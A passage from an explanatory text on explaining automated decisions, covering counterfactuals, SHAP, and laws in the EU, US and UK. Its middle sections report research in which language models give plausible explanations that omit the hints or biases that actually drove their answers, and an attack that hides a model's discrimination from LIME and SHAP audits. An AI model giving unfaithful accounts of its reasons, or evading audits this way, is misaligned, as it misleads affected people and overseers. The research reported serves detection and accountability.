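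arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is the imaginary one, f is the model's score, and y′ is 31, the score she needs. The first term grows when the imaginary applicant's score misses the target. The second grows as the imaginary applicant becomes less like the real one. In practice the computer repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ, which gives the first term more weight, until the imaginary applicant's score is close enough to 31.

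The distance d has to compare pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each difference by the "median absolute deviation" (MAD) of that fact, which measures how far a typical applicant is from the middle one:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The last column of the table gives these spreads. The applicant is six points short. She could gain them with £6,000 more income, £6,000 less debt or three more years in her job. Those changes have distances of 6/6 = 1, 6/3 = 2 and 3/2 = 1.5. Income adds the most points per unit of distance, so no mixture of changes has a shorter distance. The bank's letter would read, "If your income had been £36,000, you would have got the loan."

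The EU's highest court has also mentioned counterfactuals as a possible form of explanation. They are short and easy to use. If she does earn £36,000 and a clerk mistyped her income, she can see at once what to dispute. Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 adjustable weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then worked out what would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the two black students, the answer included being white, which showed that race affected the predictions without anyone having to interpret the 941 weights.

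A counterfactual is less reliable as advice, because it assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose the applicant takes a new job that pays £36,000. Her time in the job drops to zero, her score is 36 − 9 + 0 = 27, and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed £40,000 in the new job. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out a model of how such facts affect one another, because building an accurate one and explaining it to the public would be extremely difficult. That is a fair reason, but a bank that sends such letters should at least warn people not to change jobs because of them.

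### Dividing up the score

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a model's output. The most popular version borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to explain predictions under the name SHAP. The share of input j is

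φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every group T of inputs other than j, including the empty group, and p is the total number of inputs. For the loan, v(T) can be the score of a made-up person who has the applicant's values for the inputs in T and the average applicant's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when input j joins the group. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could join.

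Time in the job can be added to no other factors, to income alone, to debts alone, or to both. These four cases have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Replacing the average five years with her two years lowers the score from 34 to 28 in the first two cases and from 31 to 25 in the other two. The change is always −6, so the weighted average is also −6. The same calculation gives −3 for debts and 0 for income. The three effects add up to −9, the gap between her 25 points and the average applicant's 34.

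*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a shortcut for a simple weighted sum like this one. Each input's share is its weight times its distance from the average, so time in the job gets 2 × (2 − 5) = −6.

The bank could now send a second letter: "Your short time in your job accounts for two-thirds of the difference between your score and the average. Your debts account for the other third. Your income made no difference." Both letters are correct, though they seem to disagree about her income. The attribution in the second letter compares her with an average applicant, who earns the same as she does. The counterfactual in the first compares her with the pass mark, and a higher income is the smallest change that would get her there. She needs the counterfactual if she wants to apply again next year, but the attribution is more useful if she suspects that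 the bank treated her unusually.

### Too many correct answers

Both methods depend on choices that the applicant never sees. If the bank measures distance in thousands of pounds and years, without dividing by the spread, the nearest change is three more years in her job. If it adds up squared differences instead, the nearest change is £1,000 more income, £1,000 less debt and two more years in her job. That gives 31 − 8 + 8 = 31, which is also a pass. And if the typical spread in job length had been three years, income and time in the job would have tied as the nearest change under the original measure.

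This happened in the law school experiment too. With plain squared distances, the method produced impossible grade averages, such as −1.6. After Wachter and colleagues switched to the MAD measure, it left earlier grades unchanged and altered exam scores and race instead. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which seems right, but someone still has to choose which ones. A bank that wanted to avoid an argument could suggest three more years in the job and leave out the income figure, which an applicant might dispute.

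Shapley values have the same weakness. The formula gives one answer once somebody has defined the game, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out many ways to define it. Suppose the bank compares her with its average successful borrower, who earns £38,000, owes £6,000, has four years in the job and scores 40. Her shares become −8 for income, −3 for debts and −4 for time in the job. Income now makes up more than half of the explanation, although it "made no difference" in the earlier letter.

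The bank could also divide up the yes-or-no decision instead of the score. An otherwise average applicant with her debts would score 31 and get the loan, while one with her two years in the job would score 28 and be refused. This method attributes the refusal entirely to her time in the job.

An attribution can even give weight to an input that the model ignores. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives a simple model for which SHAP assigns a substantial share to an irrelevant input. This can happen when the ignored input tends to go together with one that the model uses. Suppose the bank's file includes age, which the rule does not use. Some versions of SHAP fill in missing facts from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. Young people have usually spent less time in their jobs, so these versions would attribute part of the decision to her age. She might then accuse the bank of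 age discrimination because of how its software generated the letter.

The explanation depends as much on the choice of model as on the choice of method. Suppose the bank tests a second rule, which ignores time in the job. It gives one point per £1,000 of income and subtracts three per £1,000 of debt, with a pass mark of nine. Suppose also that each rule correctly predicts repayment for 85 of every 100 past borrowers. The second rule gives the applicant 30 − 27 = 3 points, so it refuses her too, but now debt is the whole reason. The nearest counterfactual is that she owes £7,000 instead of £9,000. Under the first rule, paying off that £2,000 would have left her with 27 points, still too few for a loan.

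Since the two rules are equally accurate, the bank could pick the one whose reasons would cause fewer complaints. Her letter would still be true, but it would not justify the decision, just as a true account of Robodebt's method does not justify what it decided.

### Hiding a reason

The bank has been honest so far, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2019) shows how a dishonest one could hide discrimination from both SHAP and LIME, a related method that fits a simple rule to a model's behaviour around one decision. Both methods feed the model made-up inputs and measure how its output changes. In the Shapley calculation, these inputs include the half-real people with one woman's debts and an average person's job.

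LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on made-up inputs, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues built a model that exploits the difference by applying a biased rule to real cases and an unbiased rule to anything that looks artificial. In tests on credit and criminal justice data, the explanations looked harmless although the model still discriminated against real people. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A bank could use this trick to refuse everyone from one postcode, and an auditor using LIME would see income, debts and time in the job as the reasons instead of the postcode.

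Researchers were still working on defences six years later, in *SHLIME* (2025). The attack requires deliberate fraud, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary explanations mislead. But it matters for law, because a regulator that accepts explanations from a company's own software is trusting the company. An auditor would do better to submit pairs of realistic applications that differ in one fact, since the program could not easily tell them from genuine ones.

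### Asking a language model why

A bank could also give the whole application to a large language model, which can make the decision and write the letter. If the model refused her, the applicant could ask it why, and she would get a fluent answer, probably about her debts. But it might not be a faithful answer, meaning one that gives the actual cause of the refusal.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues raised the problem in 2023. They showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. The models then favoured the first answer to new questions, but when asked to explain their answers, they generally gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

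Companies have since built reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention such influences significantly more often than other models do. But they still often leave them out. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the working of Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

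In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, the reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly better.

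| What the hint claimed | How often the working acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have become more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was different. DeepSeek-R1 took both tests and scored 39% on Anthropic's and 74.8% on Young's. Judging Young's data a second way raised the overall average to 82.6%. The ranking of the hints is probably more informative than any single percentage. Models were least likely to acknowledge the influence of an expert or their own supposed earlier answer, which are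 the influences most likely to come up in an ordinary conversation.

A bank's customer would also usually not see the working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a keyword search of nearly the same cases, in which the hint appeared in the working but not the final answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed hints 819 times and never mentioned one in its answer. The instructions asked the models only to choose between four options, not to explain their choice, so leaving the hint out of the answer was not concealment.

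In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain their answers. When asked, for example, to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. He usually disappeared from the list, and the researchers asked why. The three models disclosed the inserted reason in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of replies when it was offensive, and in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% when it was merely odd. The other replies mostly gave respectable reasons, such as a wish to cover more fields of science.

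The experiment was artificial, since nobody would normally plant sentences in a bank's program, and the researchers' strict definition of disclosure makes these rates low estimates. Still, this is the experiment closest to a customer asking "why?", and the results were worst when the true reason was the kind a company would least want its customers to read.

### Loan decisions and what goes unmentioned

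*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that were already there rather than hints planted by researchers. The researchers gave seven models invented applications for loans, jobs and university places. A language model suggested facts that might sway the decisions, and the researchers made two versions of each application that differed in one such fact. They reported a fact only if it shifted decisions more than chance would explain and if the model's written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

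Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said they belonged to a minority religion rather than a majority one. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model's written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other.

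Five of the seven models favoured women for loans, by between 1.5 and 2.8 points, generally without mentioning it. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Across the three tasks, all the unmentioned effects of gender favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The researchers warn that other differences between the versions may have affected the direction of these effects. To check their method, they secretly instructed a model to be biased, and the method detected 85% of the planted biases.

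The effects are small, so an unmentioned fact will seldom have decided any particular application. But a stated reason can be true and relevant and still omit the fact that decided the outcome. The rejected applicant in that pair could not have discovered the problem by asking, because the letter would have cited her debts. Those debts were real and did count against her, but they didn't explain why she was refused when somebody with the same debts was not.

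### Evidence that self-explanations help

There is also good evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model saw the first one's answer and had to predict its answer about a slightly different patient, once with the first model's explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

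(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has added 6 of the 20 percentage points of possible improvement, a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations therefore contained real information about how the models decide, and it is wrong to dismiss them all as invention.

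Most of that information was not special knowledge the models had about themselves, though. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from a little over 30%. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

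An average gain helps a regulator who reads thousands of explanations, but an applicant gets only one and cannot tell whether it is misleading. Asking again may not help, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can vary between runs on the same input.

People misreport their reasons too, as participants did in classic experiments from 1977 that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites. But nobody can test a bank clerk's explanation by having her judge the same application again with one fact changed and no memory of the first time.

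### Running the decision again

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to ignore a person's race or gender did not remove its bias and sometimes made it worse. They got fairer decisions by letting the model consult a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the information. A bank that uses a program to make decisions could answer a complaint with the same check, by deleting the applicant's religion, running the decision again several times, and reporting the results.

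It matters that the bank runs the test instead of asking the model what would happen. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models predict from age and education whether people earned more than $50,000, then asked for a change that would reverse each prediction. The suggested changes worked 97% of the time, but they were often needlessly large. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%. Similarly, telling a loan applicant that she would get the loan with an income of £200,000 would be true but useless. If she were told to earn £31,000 and did, she would still be five points short.

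In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to suggest edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences that would change the model's own verdict. With each doubling in model size, the edits succeeded more often, by 12 percentage points. When the researchers made the models name their main reason first, the edits more closely matched human judgements of what mattered but changed the verdict less often. A company that adjusts its instructions to a model until its explanation letters look sensible could therefore make them less true.

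If a rejection letter cites a missing payslip, the applicant can check her own file, but it is harder for her to know whether the payslip would have made a difference. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested both questions on small models. The models chose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and said what was missing from one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints named something the profile did contain. Adding a missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one group of three models, but in a second group the difference was too small to be sure of.

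Training may make models' self-reports more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models to make choices using hidden weights, much like the points in the loan rule, and then asked them how heavily they had weighted each fact. Their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the real weights, where 1 would be perfect. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. The models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing their own reasoning, but an applicant wouldn't care about the difference if the report was accurate.

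Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. But until someone tests the model a bank actually uses, that model's explanations are best treated as suggestions about what to check.

### Recorders for robots

A delivery robot could also answer questions in words. If the woman in the wheelchair asked why it had blocked the kerb ramp, it might say that it had not detected her. Nobody on the pavement could tell whether that was the actual reason or just a plausible one, but a recording could show which it was.

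In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", like the flight recorder in an aircraft. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends that the box store what the sensors detected, the high-level decisions the software made, and the commands sent to the motors. Each entry carries the date and time, and a rugged case protects the data in a crash. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for such recorders, intended for near misses as well as accidents.

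Suppose the robot's recorder shows that the camera picked up a wheelchair at 2.14 pm, that the software labelled it a pedestrian, and that the robot went on waiting for another 40 seconds. Then the robot did detect her, whatever explanation it gives now. The recorder made those entries before anyone asked for an explanation, so they can't have been made up to provide one. They also show the order of events, and whether the fault lay in the camera, the decision or the wheels. A spoken explanation can't establish any of this without something to check it against.

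With a recording, engineers can also rerun the decision by feeding the stored camera images back into the software, and see what it does if the wheelchair comes from the other side. They need the same version of the software to do this, so the firm would have to keep old versions as well as old data.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) goes further and says that a record of the robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that follows written rules, because the log can show which rule it applied. If a neural network made the decision, the log would contain thousands of numbers, and an investigator would again have to rely on testing and attribution, with all their problems. A log from the street also can't show why somebody at the firm chose the lowest point of the kerb as a waiting place.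 To find that out, the investigator has to question the designers.

Storage is also a problem because, as *Robot Accident Investigation* notes, recorders overwrite their oldest data. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. People know to save the recording after a crash, but nothing prompts them to do so when a robot merely blocks a ramp. If the woman complains the next morning, a recorder built like a car's would already have overwritten the data about her. The one-year storage requirement in the EU's Machinery Regulation would suit complaints like hers much better, if she could get the data.

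Access to recorded data matters as much as storing it, as the Cruise case showed. The engineering body IEEE addresses part of this in its standard IEEE 7001, which grades transparency separately for different audiences, including users, accident investigators and bystanders such as the woman at the kerb. A firm therefore cannot make up for telling bystanders nothing by providing an excellent recorder for investigators.

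## When does the law require an explanation?

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. She normally hears within 30 days of applying. The duty is the same whether a clerk or a program refused her, so she can get an answer without anyone having to establish how automated the decision was.

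### How a lender finds its reasons

Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules under the Act, requires a lender to name the principal reasons for its decision. Stating that the applicant fell short of the pass mark or did not meet internal standards is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also describes two ways to extract reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a group of other people, and the lender can choose which group. The table applies both methods to the invented loan, using a pass mark of 31 and assumed figures for borrowers who only just passed.

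| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Average borrower who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for income | 30 | 30 | 34 |
| Points for debts | −9 | −6 | −7 |
| Points for years in job | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Score | 25 | 34 | 31 |

Compared with the average applicant, she lost six points on her time in the job and three on her debts, so the letter would list "length of employment" first. Compared with borrowers who just passed, she lost four points on income and two on debts, so the letter would not mention her time in the job. Under the commentary, a lender may use either method. Both are early forms of feature attribution, decades older than SHAP, and they share its weakness that the main reason depends on the comparison.

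The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her or tell her what would have changed the result. It can write "length of employment" without adding that hers was too short. She can still check the reason given in the notice, though. If she has been in her job for twelve years, she knows that somebody has made a mistake.

These methods work easily when the points for each factor simply add up, which they don't in a neural network. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of lenders, confirmed that lenders using such complex algorithms must still give specific reasons (CFPB, 2022). Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explained that a lender might break the law by using a model too complex for the lender to tell why it had refused somebody. The following year the Bureau said that a lender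 could not tick the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that reason was inaccurate (CFPB, 2023).

Neither document is still in effect. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of others. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

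The duty survives the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and a refused applicant can still sue. A court could easily reach the Bureau's old conclusion on its own, because the Act contains no exception for lenders who don't understand their own software. But an applicant can rarely show that the reason in her letter was not the real one. The Bureau, which can examine the model, is much better placed to show this, but it has stopped relying on the guidance that dealt with the problem.

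### Did Europe create a right to an explanation?

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, an organisation that collects or obtains people's data must tell them about certain automated decisions, whether or not it refuses them anything. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets them ask for this information later. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, they can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

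None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The closest wording is in the preamble, where Recital 71 refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the preamble. They also argued that a notice under Article 13 can only describe the system in general, because it goes out when the organisation collects the data, before it has decided anything. Since Article 15 uses the same words, they argued, it should require the same general description.

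Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it and lets her use her other rights, including the right to contest a decision. The timing argument is strong for Article 13 but weak for Article 15, because a person can ask under Article 15 the day after a refusal, when there is already a decision to explain. A general description of the system would be a poor basis for contesting that decision.

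*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubted whether a right to explanation would be effective, since many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a program produces a score and a bank employee signs the refusal, the bank can argue that a person decided.

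### Who decided, the bank or the credit agency?

That argument reached the EU's Court of Justice in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA disclosed the number and outlined how it calculated such scores, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it had decided nothing, since the bank had refused the loan.

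In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Calling a score a decision is odd, but the ruling puts the duty to explain on the party that has the information. It leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly relies on it heavily enough, while one that weighs the score against its own records and a conversation with the customer may not.

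Courts have also examined whether a company's staff were as involved as it claimed. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had cut off on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Later that year another court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had still not given drivers the information it owed them.

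### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A ruling on 27 February 2025 did most to settle the dispute between the scholars. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The credit score she was shown was good, so she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

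According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used, and how. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Because this was only a suggestion, another firm could comply in a different way.

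The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot comply just by handing over its algorithm or, according to the case summary on Data Protection Hub, by fully describing every step. The invented bank could probably still use its rule as the explanation if it also gave the customer the numbers it had used, since anyone can redo a sum with three numbers in it.

The ruling's most demanding requirement may be that an explanation describe the principles actually applied. If a language model writes a letter attributing a decision to an applicant's debts when her religion made the difference, the letter fails this requirement, however clear it is. But the ruling does not explain how she would find that out.

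On the main question, Selbst and Powles were closer to the Court's answer than Wachter and her colleagues, because the customer can ask about her own data and her own result. This right comes from the binding text of Article 15, so it hardly matters that the recital is not binding. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), which appeared eight months after the ruling, still calls the GDPR's right to explanation "implicit", which is now too cautious.

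The ruling gives her an explanation but not a justification. A one-line account of Robodebt's faulty method could have met this standard.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's refusal raised a common problem, because companies that sell credit scores have good reason to hide their methods from competitors. Austrian law normally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

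The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's and decides how much she may see. This resembles a drone register whose keeper knows the owner's name and decides when to release it. The procedure is fairer than letting the company judge its own claim to secrecy, but the authority or court has to understand the scoring method well enough to know which part the customer needs.

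Few people would persist as long as this customer did over a phone contract. She had won a final judgment from an Austrian court that the firm had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information. The case reached Luxembourg because she then had to go to court again to have that judgment enforced.

The GDPR could also help the woman whose home insurance premium rose after a drone recorded her trampoline. If a program set the new premium by itself, and the increase was large enough to affect her significantly, the insurer would have to tell her on request that it had used the footage and how the trampoline had affected the premium. But she wouldn't think to ask unless she suspected that a program was involved or had read the insurer's privacy notice closely.

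### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about her on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not require the decision to be based solely on the system's output, so a recruiter who chooses from a program's ranking is covered even if he makes the final choice himself.

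The right covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety systems for critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the electricity supply. The covered systems include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits.

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For example, it might write to tell a rejected job applicant that a program ranked 400 applications, that the recruiter read only the top 30, and that hers came 212th mainly because she lacked a certificate. The GDPR does not clearly give her a right to learn what the recruiter did as well as what the program did.

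Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that the GDPR, as the Court now reads it, already requires some form of explanation. Borrowers also have a newer right under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender used automated processing to assess whether a consumer could repay, she can ask for a clear explanation and a human review. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR's similar wording as an important guide to what this explanation must contain, though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

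### In force, with nothing to apply to

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is hard to tell whether anyone can use it yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the regulation postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter, which do not include Article 86.

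However, the right applies only to decisions that come from high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the right follows the high-risk timetable, which now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

Article 86 seems to give people in the EU no right to an explanation before December 2027, and that is the safer assumption until a court rules otherwise. A rejected job applicant could argue that Annex III already lists hiring programs, regardless of the date in Article 6, and a court might agree. But deployers would then have to explain systems more than a year before providers had to supply the documentation needed to understand them.

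Many people will have to wait longer, because the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, this exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. So if a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, an employer could buy another copy in 2029 and, on a literal reading, owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86. Most software changes often, which limits the exemption, but people will argue about which updates are significant.

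Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities don't get this open-ended exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. A woman refused a benefit with the help of an older system therefore faces a wait of nearly four years before that deadline. She can complain to a national authority about breaches of the Act, if her country has appointed one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which reviewed the amended Act, found that several member states had yet to do so.

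### Britain, Colorado and California

Outside the EU, three newer sets of rules differ mainly in how much human involvement releases a company from its duty.

| | Which decisions | What the person can get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to comment and contest, human intervention | In force since February 2026 |
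| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Decisions that a program materially influences, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and benefits | A description of the decision and the program's role; further details and a human review on request | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| California, privacy regulations | Significant decisions in which a program replaces or largely replaces human judgement | Notice beforehand, often a right to opt out, and an account of the program's logic on request | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

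Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they provide the safeguards in the table, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Parliament also replaced the dispute over the word "solely" with a test of meaningful human involvement, so the rules should cover an employer whose clerk approves each rejection in two seconds. Ministers can define the test further by regulation, and the data protection regulator's guidance on the new articles is still a draft.

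Article 22C entitles people to information about a decision but doesn't specify how much. Britain has kept the separate right to ask about the logic involved, but British courts don't have to follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling because it came after Britain left the EU.

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024 but repealed before it took effect, would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. Its replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires a plain description of the decision and the program's role in it within 30 days. A rejected tenant might learn that a screening program scored her application and that the landlord relied on the score, but not why the score was low. The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January and could still require more.

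The Colorado law is generous in other ways. It covers any program whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision, so a landlord cannot avoid it just by reading the file himself. A tenant who asks can also get the program's name, version number and developer, if the landlord has them. Few laws on explanation require identifying both the machine and one of the parties responsible for it. The tenant can also ask for a human review, but the landlord has to offer one only so far as it is "commercially reasonable".

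Colorado's law is weaker than the EU's on trade secrets. A deployer that withholds a trade secret must tell the consumer so, but doesn't have to show the secret to anyone else. Lenders can rely on the notice they already send under federal credit law if it contains what Colorado requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the law's start date.

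California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025. They require companies to disclose more than Colorado's law does about how a program reached its output, but they apply to fewer decisions. A company does not have to give an explanation if an employee understands the output, considers other information and has the power to change the result. The rules mention lending, but much of the data banks hold about customers is exempt because a federal financial privacy law covers it.

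Both the Californian and the British tests give companies a reason to put a person between the program and the decision. That would be an improvement if the person thought about each case, but the applicant cannot tell whether anyone did. Colorado's trigger avoids this problem, and American credit law avoids it altogether because its requirement depends only on whether the lender refused.

### New York's missing notices

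New York City has the best evidence of what happens when such a disclosure law takes effect. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. They must also tell candidates in advance that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The law does not require employers to explain a rejection, so it should be easier to obey than the laws above.

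Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers, and published the results in 2024. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool largely replaces human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Applicants and investigators cannot tell whether an employer with no notice uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

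The city did not do much better. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, most of their calls went to the wrong place.

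A candidate who doesn't know that a program screened her can't complain about it, just as people can't complain about a chatbot they took for a person. Colorado's new law may also be hard to enforce, because only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

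American credit law and the GDPR at least let people go to court themselves. This helped the customer in Austria and the drivers in Amsterdam, but their cases took years, and a trade union supported the drivers.

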